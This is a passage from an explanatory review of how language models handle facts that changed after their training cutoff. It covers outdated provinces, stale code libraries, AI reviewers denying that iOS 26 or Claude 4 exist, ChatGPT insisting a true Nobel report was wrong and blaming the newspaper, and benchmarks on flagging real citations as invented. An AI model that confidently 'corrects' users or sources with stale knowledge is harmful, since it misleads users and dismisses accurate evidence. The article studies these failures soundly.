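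In cases of conflict, adding a date brought back the newer name 61–81% of the time. Part of that success comes from how conflict is defined, since it includes only cases where a slightly differently worded date already works. The more useful comparison is with an instruction to give the current, most up-to-date fact, which worked only 15–42% of the time. In Phan and Nguyen's tests, the word "currently" worked about as well as a date for Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 when the question left out the old province, so newer assistants may handle such wording better than the base models behind the 15–42% figure.

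Hossain and colleagues also changed the models' internal activity. They ran a question with a date, copied one layer's activity at the last piece of text, and inserted it into a run of the same question without a date. In the most responsive layer, this switched the answer in 72–85% of cases. The models could therefore produce the newer fact after only a small internal change.

A developer would need to know when to make such a change, but the researchers found no reliable way to tell. They trained a detector to identify questions on which a model would prefer an outdated name. Given one such question and one other, it ranked them correctly between 47% and 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model would also need to recognize these questions to warn users about them.

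The timing of the conflicts supports the explanation based on the amount of text. In the three larger models, conflicts were most common for changes in 2020 and 2021. People had had time to write plenty about the new person after earlier changes, while later changes were more likely to be missing from the training data.

The researchers' other evidence for the importance of recent training data is weaker. Mistral and Llama shared 193 conflicts, while the two Qwen models shared 38 despite being closely related. But the Qwen models had far fewer conflicts overall, and in both pairs the shared conflicts make up roughly 40% of the shorter list.

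### Cloud services

Technical facts change with less publicity than officeholders do. *When Facts Change* (Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents evolveQA, a benchmark built from update notices for the cloud services Amazon AWS and Microsoft Azure and from World Health Organization reports on disease outbreaks. For example, Amazon's call-center service, Connect, extended customers' access to certain historical data from 14 days to 90. The right answer for each model was the latest one published before its cutoff, so every question concerned something the model could have learned.

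The researchers tested 12 models, which were right 12–51% of the time when they had to produce the answer themselves and 53–76% when they could choose from a list. After giving an outdated answer about AWS, the models picked the current one from the list 45% of the time on average. Some of those choices must have been lucky guesses, but the models also did worse on open questions about changing facts than on similar questions about stable ones. GPT-5-mini correctly answered 30% of the open questions about changing AWS facts and 55% of those about stable ones.

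One part of the benchmark resembles a user stating a new fact. Nakshatri and colleagues asked yes-or-no questions in pairs, such as whether the limit was 90 days (the true value) and whether it was 14 days (the old one), and gave credit only if both answers were right. On AWS, the models got both right for 36–43% of the pairs, compared with 25% for random guessing. A model that answers "no" to the 90-day limit is very close to wrongly correcting a user. The published scores don't separate these denials from confirmations of the old limit, so they don't show which error was more common.

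Telling the models the current date generally did not help, though Phan and Nguyen point out that the date Nakshatri and colleagues supplied was earlier than the models' cutoffs. Specifying the exact product and property in question improved accuracy by up to 11%.

The prices an assistant remembers should go out of date in a similar way. A product usually keeps its name when its price changes, so a question about the price contains no clue that the remembered figure is old. Well-documented cases of assistants denying a real price are hard to find, and the closest evidence is evolveQA's questions about service limits. It is reasonable to expect assistants to wrongly correct users about prices, but this has not yet been established.

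### Code for the wrong version

A programming library is ready-made code that other programs use. When its developers release a new version, they sometimes rename or remove parts of it, which breaks code written for the old one. tianpan.co's *Your Model Thinks Your Stack Is Two Years Old* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes a configuration file in the style of version 3 of Tailwind, a tool for styling web pages, for a project that uses version 4. The code looks good because it would have been right a couple of years earlier. The assistant replaces what the project needs with something older, though it doesn't contradict anyone.

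*GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) measured this kind of error with 328 Python programming problems. Each problem specified a version of one of 26 libraries and depended on something that had changed between versions. The researchers tested each solution with that version installed. In one problem, GPT-4o-mini had to draw a chart with version 0.13.0 of the library Seaborn, but it used a setting called "bw", which that version had replaced with two others.

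All of the library versions dated from 2014 to 2023, so most of the models had probably seen them in training. Even so, OpenAI's o1, the best of the large commercial models, solved only 51.2% of the problems, and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 50.0%. These results are from 2025, and today's models are much stronger at programming. Some failures may also have been ordinary mistakes unrelated to versions. It's hard to tell how many, because every problem involved a change between versions and there was no control group like Vietnam's unchanged places.

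With relevant documentation, GPT-4.1's score rose from 48.5% to 58.5%, and Claude 4 Sonnet had the highest score, 59.4%. Letting the models see an error message and try again often helped more, raising GPT-4.1-mini's score from 44.2% to 68.0%. Outdated memory is easier to catch in code than in news, because an assistant can run the code and see whether it works.

In a newer study from Google, *Closing the knowledge gap with agent skills*, Schmid and McDonald (2026) gave Gemini models 117 requests for code that uses Google's AI service. An answer failed if it used one of Google's old libraries. Gemini 3.0 Pro passed 6.8% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 28%. The test checks which library the code uses, so the results are weak evidence of whether the program works.

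The models could hardly have guessed the new library's name even 6.8% of the time, so they must have come across it. This is probably a case of the temporal default. Schmid and McDonald then gave the models a "skill", a short file with current model names, sample code and links to the documentation, and a tool for reading those links. Google (2026) reports a 96.6% pass rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro with the skill. The older Gemini 2.5 models improved far less, so current information helps only if the model can use it well.

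### Denying that a version exists

Some assistants go further and tell a developer that a correct name is wrong. Bugbot, a tool from the company behind the code editor Cursor, reviews changes to a program and reports possible errors. In the June 2025 forum post *FALSE BUG*, a user described updating a program from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4. Bugbot reported the new model name as invalid, although it was correct, stated that "Claude 4" did not exist, and warned that the program would fail. The user guessed that Bugbot ran on an older model and that its instructions did not include the date.

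Apple's numbering caused a similar problem. In 2025 the company jumped from iOS 18 to iOS 26. According to the post *Cursor Bugbot doesn't know iOS / Xcode 26 exists*, Bugbot objected to every code change that checked for iOS 26, saying that version "doesn't exist". It also rejected version 26.0.1 of Xcode, Apple's programming tool, saying that current versions were usually numbered 15 or 16 and that the user had confused Xcode's version numbers with those of iOS.

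An assistant may also replace the new name with an old one. On Google's developer forum, nash_g described asking for a function that used the model Gemini 2.5 Flash. The assistant kept replying that the latest version was 2.0 and that the user probably meant 2.0. This is harder to notice than a flat denial because it sounds like help with a typo. If the assistant had written the code with the older name, the program might have run without anyone noticing the change.

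Names of AI models are especially prone to this. Schmid and McDonald write that the text used to train Google's models lacks information about the models themselves but contains plenty of discussion of earlier ones. After users suspected Cursor of secretly switching them to older models, its staff explained in *Claude Sonnet 4.5 Thinking is being sometimes redirected to older models* that Claude 4's training data included information about Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and that the newer model sometimes gave the older one's name as its own. In *Overnight, Google Gemini becomes a know-it-all a-hole*, a discussion on a general message board, one person reports that Gemini 2.5 called itself version 2.0 and denied that version 2.5 existed.

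These complaints show that such mistakes reach people through tools meant to find errors, though individual complaints can't show how often assistants make them. A review tool that wrongly rejects every mention of iOS 26 wastes time and leads developers to ignore its warnings.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

The right fix depends on whether a release is missing from the model's training data or appears there too rarely. If it is missing, a date or version number in the question can't help the model recall it, and the model needs current documentation. If the model has learned the newer fact but usually gives the older one, a date or version number may be enough, and it adds only a few words.

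The Vietnamese study shows both cases. Of the 26 models that Phan and Nguyen ran on their own or rented computers, 25 did not know about the reform. These models gave the new province for at most 5% of the places in the main test, whatever the question said. But seven small models of this kind answered 71–98% of the benchmark questions correctly when the researchers gave them a passage written after the reform. Many of the models that did know about the reform needed only a date in the question to give the new province.

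A developer can use the same comparison as a rough test. If a plain question gets an outdated answer and the same question with a date or version gets the current one, the model has probably learned the newer fact. The test is less reliable when the question reveals the answer, as MiniMax-M3's guesses about mergers show. It should also include questions about a few things that haven't changed, to catch models that start reporting changes that never happened.

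Stating the version helps less with code than stating the date did with provinces. Every problem in GitChameleon 2.0 stated the version, and the best models still failed half of them. Writing code for a particular version depends on many small details, and a model may have learned that the version exists without learning what changed in it. Similarly, in the Vietnamese results, DeepSeek, GLM-5.3, Haiku 5.5 and Muse-Glimmer gave the new province for 68–84% of the places whose province had disappeared, but the new name for at most 4% of renamed wards.

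Documentation works in both cases, so it is the safer choice when a developer can't tell which one applies. Users in the Cursor thread *Outdated Programming Knowledge for all Models* recommend adding a library's current documentation to the conversation, turning on web search, or stating the version in the project's standing instructions. In the developer documentation for its own service, Google acknowledges that coding assistants often suggest outdated models and libraries, and recommends a rule that makes the assistant consult the live documentation before writing any code. Google reports a pass rate of 96.3% when the skill and live documentation are used together.

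Old documents have to be kept away from models, or at least from small ones. When Phan and Nguyen supplied passages from both before and after the reform, the seven small models gave outdated answers 14–30% of the time. Adding each passage's date reduced this by at most four percentage points. Five models that had already learned about the reform gave outdated answers only 0–5% of the time, but they were also larger or came from other companies, which may partly explain the difference.

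Documentation that is current now will eventually go out of date too. Schmid and McDonald warn that users have to update the skill themselves, and that forgotten copies could end up "doing more harm than good". For example, a copy of Google's *Gemini-skills gemini-api-dev* in an online directory includes the instructions "These rules override your training data. Your knowledge is outdated." It then lists Gemini 3.1 Pro and several older models as the current ones. Google has since released Gemini 4, so a developer who still has that copy in a project is telling the assistant to trust an outdated list over anything newer it may have learned.

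## Why unfamiliar news is treated as false

A model can also deny a true statement when it has no information about the event. *Who won the Nobel Peace Prize?* (Earp, 2026) gives a clear example. On 6 January 2026, Earp read in a *New York Times* article about Venezuela that the opposition leader María Corina Machado had won the Nobel Peace Prize, and he asked ChatGPT 5.2 why.

ChatGPT replied that Machado "did not receive the Nobel Peace Prize". It added that she had shared the European Parliament's Sakharov Prize with Edmundo González Urrutia in 2024, and that the question probably arose because people often loosely call that a peace prize. She had won the Sakharov Prize, but she had also won the Nobel Peace Prize. The Norwegian Nobel Committee announced it on 10 October 2025, about six weeks after the model's knowledge cutoff of 31 August 2025, which is listed on OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Chat*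 page.

Earp then pasted in the sentence from the newspaper. ChatGPT called it "factually wrong" and suggested that the *Times* had either confused the two prizes or misstated the fact. It said this sort of error "materially misleads readers" and that the paper should correct it. By then Earp had started to wonder whether the *Times* and his own memory of the headlines were both wrong, so he searched Google for another source to show ChatGPT.

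ChatGPT had attributed Earp's question to his confusion and the article to the newspaper's confusion. A model that reasons this way can't learn anything from a source that contradicts its memory, because it treats the contradiction as a reason to distrust the source. Confusion was also a less believable explanation for the article, since a newspaper is less likely than a user to mix up two prizes. The same sentence in the article added that Donald Trump covets the prize and that Machado had dedicated it to him, which would be odd to write about an award from the European Parliament.

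Other users have had the same experience with bigger news. The blog post *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot* describes a chatbot insisting that Nicolás Maduro was still president in Caracas after American forces had taken him to New York.

### What a missing memory proves

It is sometimes reasonable for a model to doubt an event because it has no memory of it. If a user said that Machado had won the Peace Prize in 2015, a model with no memory of this would be right to object, since many pages written before its cutoff would have mentioned it. But if an event is supposed to have happened after the cutoff, the model would have no memory of it whether or not it happened.

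The difference can be written in terms of two probabilities. Let *m* be the chance that the model fails to recall a real event from before its cutoff, and *q* the chance that a reported event, if real, came after the cutoff.

If the event never happened, the model has no memory of it (leaving aside false memories). If the event did happen, there are two ways for the model to have no memory of it. With probability *q*, it came after the cutoff. With probability 1 − *q*, it came before, and then the model fails to recall it with probability *m*. The total chance of having no memory of a real event is therefore *q* + (1 − *q*)*m*. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives

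odds after = odds before × [*q* + (1 − *q*)*m*].

The table uses illustrative numbers, based on the assumptions that the model recalls 98% of real events of this kind from before its cutoff (*m* = 0.02) and that, before the model checks its memory, the odds that the user is right are 9 to 1.

| Chance that the event, if real, came after the cutoff (*q*) | Multiplier | Odds that it happened | Probability |
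|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.18 to 1 | 15% |
| 0.1 | 0.118 | 1.06 to 1 | 52% |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 4.59 to 1 | 82% |
| 0.9 | 0.902 | 8.12 to 1 | 89% |

In the first row, the model ignores its cutoff, and a statement that began as 90% likely ends up probably false. Allowing even a 10% chance that the event is recent brings the probability back to about 50%. There is also less reason to doubt a statement about an obscure event. If the model recalls only half of such events (*m* = 0.5), then failing to recall one leaves a probability of 82% even when the event is certainly not recent.

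For the Nobel Peace Prize, *q* is unusually easy to estimate. The committee announces the prize every October, so a model with a cutoff of August 2025 should know every winner through 2024. If Machado had won, it must have been in October 2025 or later, so *q* was close to 1 and the missing memory was almost no evidence that she hadn't won.

A model that gets the date wrong will also get *q* wrong. If it still treats August 2025 as the current date, it leaves no time after its cutoff for real events, so its *q* is zero. Gemini's mistaken dates can lead to wrong corrections in this way. Models' mistakes about their own cutoffs are a less likely cause, because models usually give a cutoff that is too early, which should raise *q* and make them more likely to accept news.

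Even with *q* at zero, the newspaper passage should have changed the answer. Suppose the *Times* is 100 times as likely to print such a sentence if Machado won as if she didn't. The odds that she won then rise from 0.18:1 to 18:1, a probability of about 95%. A ratio lower than 100 could be reasonable if the user might have invented the quotation, but ChatGPT attributed the error to the *Times*.

The formula describes how much evidence a missing memory provides, so it can be used to check whether a model gives that evidence too much weight. Language models don't necessarily calculate anything like this.

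### Real papers flagged as invented

Scientific citations are useful for such a check because a paper either exists or doesn't, and it has a date. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tests how well language models detect citations that other language models made up. Such citations have become a problem for scientific conferences. The company GPTZero found them in 53 of the 4,841 papers that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted in 2025.

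In the basic test, each model saw one citation at a time, without search tools, and labelled it valid, hallucinated or uncertain. The false positive rate is the share of real papers that a model labelled as hallucinated, leaving out those it called uncertain. Labelling a real paper as hallucinated resembles wrongly correcting a user, although nobody in the test argues that the paper exists.

The main benchmark uses real papers from 2021 to 2023. To test newer papers, the researchers built a separate set of 448 citations, with 300 real papers from six conferences in 2024 and 2025 and 148 fakes made by altering real citations. The table shows nine of the twelve models. A cutoff marked "by" is the researchers' estimate of the latest possible date.

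| Model | Cutoff | Real papers flagged, 2021–2023 | Real papers flagged, 2024–2025 | Fakes caught in the newer set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | by August 2024 | 14.6% | 76.3% | 93.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | September 2024 | 41.1% | 75.9% | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | 10.0% | 59.5% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | January 2025 | 5.0% | 25.0% | 62.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | June 2025 | 53.3% | 80.9% | 98.6% |
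| Mistral Large | by mid-2025 | 25.0% | 79.3% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | 22.8% | 41.3% | 89.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | by August 2025 | 12.7% | 12.0% | 81.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | by October 2025 | 7.2% | 7.3% | 71.6% |

GPT-5.1 flagged as fake 56.2% of the real papers from 2024 and 99.3% of those from 2025, a steep rise that its average obscures. It also caught a larger share of the fakes than in the older set (95.8%, up from 83.7%), but only because it was flagging nearly everything.

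A later cutoff helps, but it can't be the whole explanation. GPT-5.4, whose cutoff is eleven months later than GPT-5.1's, flagged 28.0% of the papers from 2024 and 56.8% of those from 2025. But the two Gemini models have the same cutoff, and Flash's false positive rate was more than twice Pro's. Qwen3-235B, with a cutoff of June 2025, flagged four in five real papers, while Sonnet 4.6, whose cutoff is at most a couple of months later, flagged about one in eight. Kim and colleagues suspect that much of the difference comes from post-training, particularly whether it teaches a model to say it doesn't know.

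### Familiar papers or better judgment

The two Claude models may have held steady because they had seen the papers. The real papers came from DBLP, a public index of computer science publications, and the models' training data may have included its records. To check this, Kim and colleagues gave three models the titles and years of 150 real papers from 2024 and 2025 and asked for the authors and the conference. They counted a paper as recalled if the surnames the model gave overlapped enough with the true list.

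| Model | Papers recalled | Papers flagged as fake | Recalled papers accepted | Unrecalled papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0% | 92% | – | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 24% | 87% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29% | 13% | 91% | 84% |

The multiplier in the formula above is the share of real papers that a model can't recall. For GPT-5.1 it is 1, because the model recalled none of them. Its failure to recall one of these papers was therefore no evidence of whether the paper existed, yet it flagged 92% of them. For Opus 4.7 the multiplier is 0.71, which would lower odds of 9 to 1 only to about 6 to 1. Opus accepted most of the papers it couldn't recall, as it should. It wasn't accepting everything, since it caught 71.6% of the fakes in the newer set.

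Naming a paper's authors from its title is harder than recognizing a full citation, so the test may have undercounted the papers the models had memorized. Kim and colleagues consider memorization largely ruled out for Opus 4.7 but only partly for Sonnet 4.6. They also tested a model from a third company, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 300 of the newer citations. It flagged 36% of the real papers, versus 29% for Sonnet and 93% for GPT-5.1 on the same citations, so the lower rates are not unique to Anthropic's models.

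Sonnet's false positive rate was 12%, 24% and 29% in three of these tests. The samples differed, but the models also seem to have changed. Between May and September 2026, Opus 4.7's rate on the older papers rose from 7.2% to 15.4%, although Kim and colleagues used the same prompt, settings and model name. Rewording the prompt changed a model's rate by 10 to 37 percentage points. The ranking of the models is more reliable than any single figure, and the gap between GPT-5.1 and the Claude models is much larger than these fluctuations.

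The researchers also tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 100 of the older citations. These models flagged at most 3.3% of the real papers, far fewer than GPT-5.1 did. This is encouraging, but the papers date from 2021 to 2023, so the result doesn't show how GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro would treat a paper from after its cutoff.

### Missing from a database

In HALLMARK, letting a model look the paper up often made false alarms more common. Kim and colleagues let GPT-5.1 make up to five lookups per citation in three databases, CrossRef, OpenAlex and arXiv. On the older papers, this raised the share of fakes it caught from 83.7% to 96.7%, but it also raised its false positive rate from 41.1% to 47.8%. With a different lookup tool, Sonnet 4.6's false positive rate rose from 12.7% to 43.1%.

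The models tended to flag a citation as soon as one database returned no match, even though real papers are often missing from at least one database. This is the same mistake as in the Machado exchange, except that the models relied on a database instead of their memory. The problem should be worse for new papers, because several of these databases take weeks or months to add a preprint, but the researchers measured the effect of lookups only on older papers.

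The instructions probably matter more than the lookups. Kim and colleagues also wrote a rule-based program, bibtex-updater, that checks citations against databases. When they ran it on every citation and put its findings in GPT-5.1's prompt, the model flagged only 14.4% of the older real papers. A two-stage system, in which the program decided the clear cases and passed only the uncertain ones to Sonnet 4.6, did even better, catching 99.0% of the fakes while flagging 3.7% of the real papers. The researchers developed the program alongside the benchmark, so it would probably do worse elsewhere. They recommend flagging a paper only when several databases lack it or when its details contradict a record, and sending other doubtful cases to a person.

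### A reminder about the cutoff

Kim and colleagues also tried adding a short note to the prompt. In it, they told the model that "your training data has a knowledge cutoff" and to answer "uncertain" if the paper might be newer than the cutoff or if the model couldn't recall it with confidence.

| Model | Recent real papers flagged, without and with the note | "Uncertain" on recent citations, with the note | "Uncertain" on older citations, without and with the note |
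|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 75.9% → 0.0% | 94.4% | 0.0% → 52.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 80.9% → 0.0% | 99.8% | 0.2% → 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.5% → 47.0% | 19.2% | 1.2% → 0.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.6% → 9.7% | 48.9% | 3.3% → 8.7% |

The two perfect scores mean very little because the flagged percentages exclude citations the model called uncertain. GPT-5.1 reached a verdict on about 25 of the 448 recent citations, and Qwen3-235B on about one. Both models also became unsure about older papers, so the note made them less useful as checkers. Only Sonnet 4.6 responded roughly as intended, becoming much more cautious about recent papers and slightly more so about old ones.

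Kim and colleagues conclude that such reminders work mainly by making models abstain, and that the effect doesn't carry over from one model to another. The note's wording may partly explain these results. It didn't give the cutoff date, which models are poor at estimating. It also told models to answer "uncertain" about any paper they didn't confidently remember, whatever its age. GPT-5.1 may have abstained on half of the older papers because it followed that instruction, rather than because it confused them with new ones. A note that gave the model's actual cutoff date and left out that instruction would be a fairer test of whether a model can use the date.

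Abstaining is still better than accusing a scientist of inventing a source. In Earp's case, ChatGPT only needed to reply that the prize might be too recent to be in its training data.

### Two fact-checking studies that disagree

Fact-checking studies might be more relevant to news, since citations are an unusual kind of claim. In two 2025 studies, language models judged claims that professional fact-checkers had already examined. The studies had opposite findings on claims from after the cutoff.

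*RealFactBench* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on claims from fact-checking websites such as Snopes and PolitiFact and on general-knowledge statements from existing datasets. The models could answer true, false or unknown. All seven did worse on claims from 2025 than on claims from before 2024. GPT-4o's macro-F1, which weights performance on true and false claims equally, fell from 70.1% to 48.7%, and its "unknown" answers rose from 7.5% to 29%. The score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the seven, fell from 72.9% to 64.4%.

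*Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (Saju, Bleier et al., 2025) tested five models on 61,514 claims in 30 languages. GPT-4o's accuracy was 72.6% on claims from before its cutoff and 80.5% on claims from after it. GPT-3.5's rose even more, from 66.1% to 79.8%. These results suggest that models judge news more accurately when it dates from after their cutoff.

Saju and colleagues offer several other possible explanations for this result. Some claims made after the cutoff may concern earlier events. OpenAI may have trained its models further on newer data. The models may also judge claims by how they sound, using cues such as formal language and detail. The researchers were able to test the first explanation by collecting 3,033 newer claims and using GPT-4o to pick out those about events after the cutoff. GPT-4o's accuracy on these claims was 83.5%, slightly higher than on the others, so claims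 about earlier events don't explain the result.

GPT-4o also declined to judge 43% of the claims in the main set, and it reached a verdict on only 917 of the 1,970 newer claims about events after its cutoff. The 83.5% accuracy covers only those 917. Of all 1,970 claims, GPT-4o judged 39% correctly.

Yang and colleagues describe a Chinese model, Moonshot-V1, that seems to judge claims by how they sound. It tended to label emotionally charged statements as rumors without evidence. This would help a model catch a lot of misinformation, but it could also lead the model to reject real news that is dramatic.

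### Tests made mostly of false claims

The choice of score may explain much of the disagreement. Accuracy counts correct verdicts on true and false claims together, so it depends on the mix of claims. If 80% of the claims in a test are false, a program that always answers "false" is 80% accurate. Its macro-F1 is only 44%, because macro-F1 averages its scores of 89% on the false claims and zero on the true ones. Yang and colleagues also report the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for guesses unrelated to the truth, such as always answering "false". GPT-4o's coefficient fell from 0.405 on the older claims to −0.022 on the newer ones.

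GPT-5.1's results in HALLMARK show how large this effect can be. The table applies the model's detection and false positive rates to tests with different shares of fakes.

| Share of fakes in the test | Accuracy at its rates for 2021–2023 papers | Accuracy at its rates for 2024–2025 papers |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 28% |
| 33% | 67% | 48% |
| 90% | 81% | 89% |

The model behaves the same way in every row of a column. When a third of the citations are fake, as in HALLMARK's newer set, its accuracy is much lower on newer papers. When 90% are fake, its accuracy rises, even though it wrongly rejects almost twice as large a share of the real papers. A model that tends to disbelieve claims therefore scores well on a test made mostly of false ones, and that tendency can look like an improvement.

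This may well have happened in the study by Saju and colleagues. Fact-checkers mostly examine claims that someone has reason to doubt, and the researchers also counted "partly false" and "misleading" claims as false, which makes "false" a safer guess. Claims up to 2020 came from an existing dataset, and later ones came from a feed of fact-checks that news organizations publish. GPT-3.5's cutoff was September 2021, so comparing claims from before and after it largely means comparing the two sources. If the feed contains a larger share of false claims, GPT-3.5 could have been more accurate on the later claims without being any better at telling true claims from false ones.

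The evidence doesn't show that these models answered "false" to everything. Saju and colleagues cite an earlier study in which ChatGPT was more accurate on true claims than on false ones. They also report that four of the five models accepted a false story that Alfamart, an Indonesian shop chain, was handing out 6,000 coupons as pandemic relief. The fifth, GPT-4o, gave no verdict.

RealFactBench's scores suit this question better, but its comparison has a similar weakness, since some of the decline may come from harder questions. Its older claims probably include many of the general-knowledge statements, such as one that brown is the most common eye color, while its newer ones are more likely to concern events. A correlation near zero also doesn't show whether GPT-4o was denying true news or believing false rumors.

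Yang and colleagues found that web search raised GPT-4o's macro-F1 across the whole benchmark from 64.5% to 83.8%. But to save money, they used search only on claims that the model had first got wrong. Search corrected 53% of those, and it could not turn a correct answer into a wrong one, as the database lookups did in HALLMARK.

News that people mention to an assistant is probably true far more often than the claims on a fact-checking website. Everyday conversations are therefore closer to the first row of the table, where GPT-5.1 would be wrong nearly three times out of four if it behaved as it does on recent papers. Reference lists contain an even smaller share of false items. Kim and colleagues take 2% as a realistic share of invented citations, and at that rate only about 4% of the citations GPT-5.1 flagged as invented would actually be invented, even for papers from before its cutoff.

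## How models weigh a user's word against memory and documents

When Earp argued with ChatGPT about the Nobel Peace Prize, it rejected his statement and then the newspaper sentence he pasted in. Most of the tests described so far can't explain this, because they gave models a claim without saying who had made it. Li, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, directly compared how models treat claims from users and claims from documents. The 27 models they tested were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, versions of Meta's Llama 3 and 3.1, and the Chinese Qwen3 family.

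### Thirteen versions of each question

The questions were multiple choice and came from two existing sets, one on everyday common sense and one on arithmetic. Each question had 13 versions:

- One version had no assertions, which showed what the model would answer on its own.
- Four versions had a single assertion, which came from either a user or a document and was either right or wrong.
- Eight versions had an assertion from each source. These covered the four combinations of right and wrong, with the user first or the document first.

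A model might therefore read that a user believes the answer is "library" and that a document gives "bookshop", followed by the question. It had to reply with a single letter, so it could not abstain. The researchers' template attributed a claim to a document, but there was no real document.

Li and colleagues fitted a logistic regression for each model and question set to estimate how much three factors multiplied the odds of a right answer: whether the model had been right on its own, what the user asserted and what the document asserted. The table gives some of the results. Its last column divides the user's multiplier by the document's, so a figure below 1 means the document had more influence.

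| Model | Questions | Model right on its own | Right assertion from user | Right assertion from document | User ÷ document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Common sense | 70.0 | 7.9 | 10.5 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o | Arithmetic | 11.2 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3 8B, before post-training | Arithmetic | 8.2 | 59.8 | 49.9 | 1.20 |
| Llama 3 8B, after post-training | Arithmetic | 8.2 | 12.1 | 18.5 | 0.65 |
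| Qwen3 8B, without reasoning | Arithmetic | 10.9 | 15.6 | 16.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3 8B, with reasoning | Arithmetic | 8.9 | 3.3 | 3.4 | 0.99 |

### A small preference for documents

Documents had more influence than users in 39 of the 54 combinations of 27 models and two question sets, though the preference was usually mild. The ratio of user influence to document influence averaged about 0.9 and ranged from 0.43 for a small Qwen3 model to 1.55 for Llama 3.1 70B before post-training.

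Post-training strengthened the preference for documents over users. In the Llama family, the average ratio fell from 1.19 to 0.85, a change from favoring users to favoring documents. In the Qwen3 family, it fell from 0.95 to 0.84. Li and colleagues suggest that post-training may reward reliance on authoritative sources. The shift is a little surprising, since people often blame post-training for making assistants too eager to agree with users.

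The wording of an assertion could matter more than its source. The researchers either inserted the answer into a stock sentence or had GPT-4o write a claim that fitted the question. With GPT-4o's more natural claims, the ratio rose from 0.85 to 0.97 on common sense and from 0.84 to 0.99 on arithmetic, so the preference for documents nearly vanished. The models also relied less on their own knowledge.

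Pasting in an article should therefore make a model only slightly more likely to accept a fact than simply stating it would. The advantage could be even smaller in a real chat, because the pasted text is part of the user's message and the model can't verify that the user copied it faithfully. But a real article also contains far more detail than the one-line claims in this study, which could make the advantage larger.

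### Accepting right and wrong assertions alike

The regression shows how much influence each source had, but not whether the models gave way at the right times. Li and colleagues measured that with two rates, both taken from the versions with a single assertion:

- **Resistance** is the share of questions a model had right on its own for which it kept its answer when the assertion was wrong.
- **Acceptance** is the share of questions it had wrong on its own for which it switched to the right answer when the assertion was right.

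An ideal model would score 1 on both resistance and acceptance. Average resistance ranged from 0.31 to 0.41, depending on the question set and the source, and average acceptance ranged from 0.78 to 0.90. The models usually took good advice, but they dropped a correct answer more often than they kept it. Li and colleagues call a model "impressionable" if its resistance is below 0.5 and its acceptance is at least 0.5. In each comparison, between 18 and 26 of the 27 models met this definition.

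On the commonsense questions, wrong assertions cut the probability of the right answer by 7.3 bits on average, equivalent to dividing it by about 160. Right assertions raised it by around 2 bits, or roughly fourfold, though it had less room to rise. When the user and the document contradicted each other, their effects largely cancelled out.

The closest this study comes to a wrong correction is when a user gives the right answer and the model keeps its own wrong one. Models accepted the right answer 78–90% of the time, and in the other 10–22% they either kept their wrong answer or switched to another wrong one. But the questions were about common sense and arithmetic, where a model can check an assertion by reasoning, which it can't do for the result of last month's election. The models are also old, and today's may behave differently. The study therefore measures how readily models give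 way in general, and its rates don't carry over to recent facts.

### Training a model to resist

Li and colleagues then tried to improve two of the smaller models with further training. They trained one copy of each model only on questions without assertions, and another on all 13 versions of the questions. The last two columns of the table give the share of questions answered correctly when every assertion was right and when every assertion was wrong.

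| Model | Further training | Resistance | Acceptance | Correct with right assertions | Correct with wrong assertions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 0.25 | 0.86 | 93.6% | 16.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | Questions only | 0.38 | 0.79 | 90.4% | 27.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | All 13 versions | 0.59 | 0.65 | 85.8% | 44.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | None | 0.18 | 0.92 | 96.7% | 10.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | Questions only | 0.31 | 0.88 | 96.7% | 21.4% |
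| Qwen3 8B | All 13 versions | 0.67 | 0.65 | 89.6% | 51.7% |

Training on all 13 versions made both models much harder to mislead. Li and colleagues describe them as still willing to accept corrections, which seems generous. On questions Qwen3 would have got wrong, it failed to accept 8% of correct assertions before the training and 35% after.

The models did get better at telling true assertions from false ones. If a model accepted both at the same rate, its rate of resisting false assertions and its rate of accepting true ones would add up to about 1. That total rose from 1.10 to 1.32 for Qwen3 and from 1.11 to 1.24 for Llama. Some of the gain came from learning the subject, since training on the questions alone raised the totals to 1.19 and 1.17.

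Whether the full training helps overall depends on how often users are right. For Qwen3, it loses about 7 percentage points when users' assertions are right and gains about 41 when they are wrong. On questions that come with assertions, it therefore does more harm than good once more than about 85% of the assertions are true. For Llama, the threshold is 78%. People who mention news to an assistant are probably right more often than that.

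The mix of training examples may explain the loss of acceptance. Four of the 13 versions contain only right assertions, four only wrong ones, and four one of each. If the versions appeared equally often, half of the assertions were wrong. A model trained on that mix would learn to distrust most users more than they deserve, so a developer who tried this method would need to choose the proportions of right and wrong assertions carefully.

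A simple instruction also helped. When Li and colleagues told Qwen3 8B, with reasoning turned on, to rely only on its own knowledge, its resistance rose from 0.45 to 0.57 and it stayed just as open to right assertions. Telling it to rely only on the user lowered its resistance to 0.33. The first instruction is reasonable for arithmetic, but for recent events it would encourage wrong corrections, because it tells the model to ignore anyone who might know what has happened since its cutoff.

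### Giving up correct answers under pressure

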